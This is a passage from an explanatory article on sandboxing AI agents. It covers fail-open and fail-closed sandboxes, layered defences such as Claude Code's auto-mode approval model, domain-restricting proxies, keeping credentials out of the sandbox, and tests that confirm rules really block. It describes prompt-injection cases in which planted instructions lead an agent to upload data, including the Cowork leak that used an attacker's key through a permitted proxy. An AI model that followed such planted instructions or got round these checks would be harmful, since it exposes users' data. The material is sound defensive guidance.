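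Faults in a sandbox can also stop work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an incident from June of that year. A change to the default configuration made flows depend on a type of network connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. New and uncustomised projects couldn't start flows while the sandbox was on, although custom setups still worked. A team with a deadline would have been tempted to switch the sandbox off and might have forgotten to switch it back on.

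Operators can reduce the downsides of both choices. GitLab recommends a firewall outside the job, for example on the runner's machine, which still limits network access if the sandbox doesn't start. Stopping is less disruptive if the agent can resume later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), OpenAI's development kit stores an agent's state outside the sandbox. If the container is lost, a new one continues from the last checkpoint.

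Rules on operations can also fail open or closed. When AWS's gateway starts a session with an empty history, a spending cap fails open, but a rule that requires an earlier approval fails closed.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

The usual response to these problems is to combine several defences. Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second defence adds nothing and 10% still get through.

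In the phishing exercise, several defences that depend on the user's intent could have missed the pasted request, but blocking the outside address would have stopped the upload. Anthropic therefore advises developers to restrict the environment first and then influence the model's behaviour.

Claude Code's auto mode, one such layer, uses a model to approve or block commands. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a session with 100 harmless commands is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Because about 17% of overeager actions get through, Anthropic presents auto mode as an addition to a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

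GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* addresses the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. For flows on its runners, GitLab uses a sandbox and limits on scope and tools to break this combination. The other two modes that GitLab compares rely mainly on human approval unless someone sets strict limits on their tools.

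When planted instructions lead an agent to make harmful calls, each layer can stop some that the others allow. Anthropic also favours checking tool results before the model reads them. Once a planted instruction has led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Combining layers helps against a malicious server only if at least one layer is outside the server and the server can't bypass it. To handle a server that hangs or uses too many resources, the combination must also include timeouts and caps on memory and spending.

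Each added layer also adds code that can fail. Anthropic found that established virtual machines and system-call filters were reliable in its products, while its own proxy let the Cowork files out. It therefore warns developers about components they build themselves.

### Narrower destinations

Anthropic nevertheless fixed the Cowork leak with another custom proxy, because no standard component could match requests to sessions. The new proxy passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' software.

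Other sandboxes can apply similar checks. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes proxies that customers can program to allow, change or refuse each request that leaves a sandbox. One sample rule permits only GET requests, which normally fetch information without changing it. This helps prevent accidental changes but is weak against data theft, because the address in a GET request can carry data out of the sandbox.

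Administrators can also stop individual projects from widening the list. In GitLab's strict mode, a project can forbid more domains, but GitLab ignores any extra domains the project tries to allow. In the flexible mode, GitLab merges the project's additions with the administrator's list.

These narrower rules make it harder for a malicious server to contact its author, provided that all its traffic goes through the proxy. They also block attempts to send data to an unapproved service or account when planted instructions call for it. They don't stop an attack that uses the same function and account as the task, as a redirected payment might. They also don't stop a server from hanging or using too much memory.

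A proxy that checks more than a request's destination needs to read the contents of encrypted requests, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Its rules also require maintenance and may need to change whenever the service changes its interface.

### Credentials kept outside the sandbox

A program can't steal a password that never enters its environment. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's keychain. For each session, it gives the virtual machine a separate token that has fewer rights and can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. OpenAI's development kit separates the software that runs the agent from the environment where model-written code runs, and keeps credentials out of that environment. Cloudflare's proxy adds the key to a request after the request has left the sandbox, much as Strands Box replaces its placeholders.

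Cloudflare considers ordinary tokens the least secure option because the operator has to trust that nothing in the sandbox will leak them. Short-lived tokens tied to an agent's identity reduce this risk, but many services don't accept them. Cloudflare sells the proxy it recommends, so its comparison isn't neutral, but the advantage of keeping the token out of the sandbox doesn't depend on its product.

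Anthropic's two cases show that keeping credentials out of an agent's reach protects the credentials but not other files, which need separate protection. In the phishing exercise, there would have been nothing to steal if the credentials had been out of Claude's reach. In the Cowork case, the user's credentials were already outside the virtual machine, but this made no difference because the upload used the attacker's key.

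A malicious local server in such a sandbox can't copy a key and use it later from another machine. A remote server still receives whatever token the client sends, so the user has to limit what that token permits. Planted instructions can't make the agent reveal a key it doesn't have, but they can make it misuse the access the proxy provides. For example, an agent without the payment key may still be able to request a refund. For the same reason, this defence doesn't stop a server that hangs or runs up charges through a service it is allowed to use.

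### Tests that a rule really blocks

Many of these failures show up only when someone tries a forbidden action. GitLab warns that its sandbox rules are easy to get wrong, because the effect of a project's allowlist depends on the administrator's settings and on whether the sandbox started. It recommends testing them with a flow that prints evidence of what the sandbox allowed and blocked.

A useful test runs in the same image and with the same permissions as the agent, and uses only harmless actions:

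- **Network and files:** try one permitted request and one forbidden request, and do the same with files. If the tester tries only the forbidden request, a broken connection will look like a working rule.
- **Failure of the sandbox:** make the sandbox unavailable on purpose and check that the job stops.
- **Time:** call a tool that simply waits for longer than the timeout. Check that its process and any subprocesses have ended, since the client may have stopped waiting without stopping the work.
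- **Memory:** exceed the cap in a disposable container and check that the host and its other servers keep running.

OpenAI documents that Codex can export logs of its network proxy's decisions to allow or deny each connection. A tester can use these logs to confirm that a request failed because a rule blocked it, not because the remote service was unavailable.

Tests with fake data are useful for remote tools, whose operators can change them without notice. Anthropic recommends such tests for any tool outside its reviewed directory. After the phishing exercise, its staff discussed the malicious prompt on Slack and realised that some internal agents read those messages. They added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text. Similar strings in fake files can help reveal where a tool sends data.

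Tests can address all three threats, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thinks to try. A malicious server may behave well during the test and change later. A test of planted instructions covers only the actions it includes. A time limit that stops one waiting process may not stop another that has moved to an online service. Cowork's original proxy would have passed a test that tried only forbidden domains. A tester would have found the leak only by trying an unwanted upload to a permitted domain.

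Operators should therefore test what each approved destination can do and whether unapproved ones are blocked. They should repeat the tests whenever the image, the rules or the sandbox software changes, because even a routine update to the defaults can change what happens, as it did at GitLab in June.
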